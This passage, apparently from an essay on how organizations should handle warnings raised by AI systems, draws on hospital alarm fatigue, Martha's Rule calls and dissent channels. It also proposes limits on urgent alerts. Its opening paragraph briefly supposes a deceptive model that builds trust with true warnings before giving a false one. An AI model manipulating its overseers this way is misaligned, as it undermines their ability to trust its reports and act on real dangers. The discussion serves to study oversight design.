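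The drawback is that the right response to a real danger may occasionally be on the excluded list. Reviewers would then need independent evidence before acting, and might act on a correct warning too late. A patient manipulator could also build trust with true warnings before giving a false one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes honest models, so its success with weaker judges doesn't answer this objection. We don't know how well a limited list of precautions would work against a capable, deceptive model.

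### If people stop listening

Hospital staff who hear frequent false alarms learn to ignore real ones. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* cites research in which only 10% to 20% of clinical alarms needed intervention. Alarms can sound hundreds of times a day in an intensive care unit. In one survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* links this fatigue to slower responses and to staff turning alarms down or off.

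This can make a low threshold harmful even if each warning is worth acting on. Suppose an organization receives 100 warnings, of which 10 are right, and its staff act on 90% of them. With the same costs as before, the net benefit is 360. The organization then lowers its standards and accepts another 400 warnings, of which 12 are right, or 3%, which is above the 2% threshold. If staff still act on 90% of all warnings, the net benefit rises to 540. If the extra warnings tire them so much that they act on only half, it falls to 300.

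The number of alarms may matter more than the share that are false. About 19% of Martha's Rule calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment, which is close to the 10% to 20% of clinical alarms that needed intervention. But each hospital site received an average of only five or six calls in March 2026, rather than hundreds a day. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of alarms, because a call comes from a worried person, who may be harder to ignore than a monitor.

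Formal dissent channels have the opposite problem: they receive few dissents. The NRC handles about ten or fewer a year, and the State Department averaged almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017. These numbers are unlikely to exhaust reviewers, but they may mean that people have given up on the channel.

An AI system can produce thousands of warnings in an afternoon, so an organization would probably need to limit how many it treats as urgent. It could combine warnings that rely on the same evidence and give each model a fixed number of urgent alerts a month. The model would then have to save its alerts for the cases where danger was most likely and the possible loss was greatest. Warnings beyond the limit would still go into the log, where reviewers could sample them at random and raise the limit if they kept finding real dangers.
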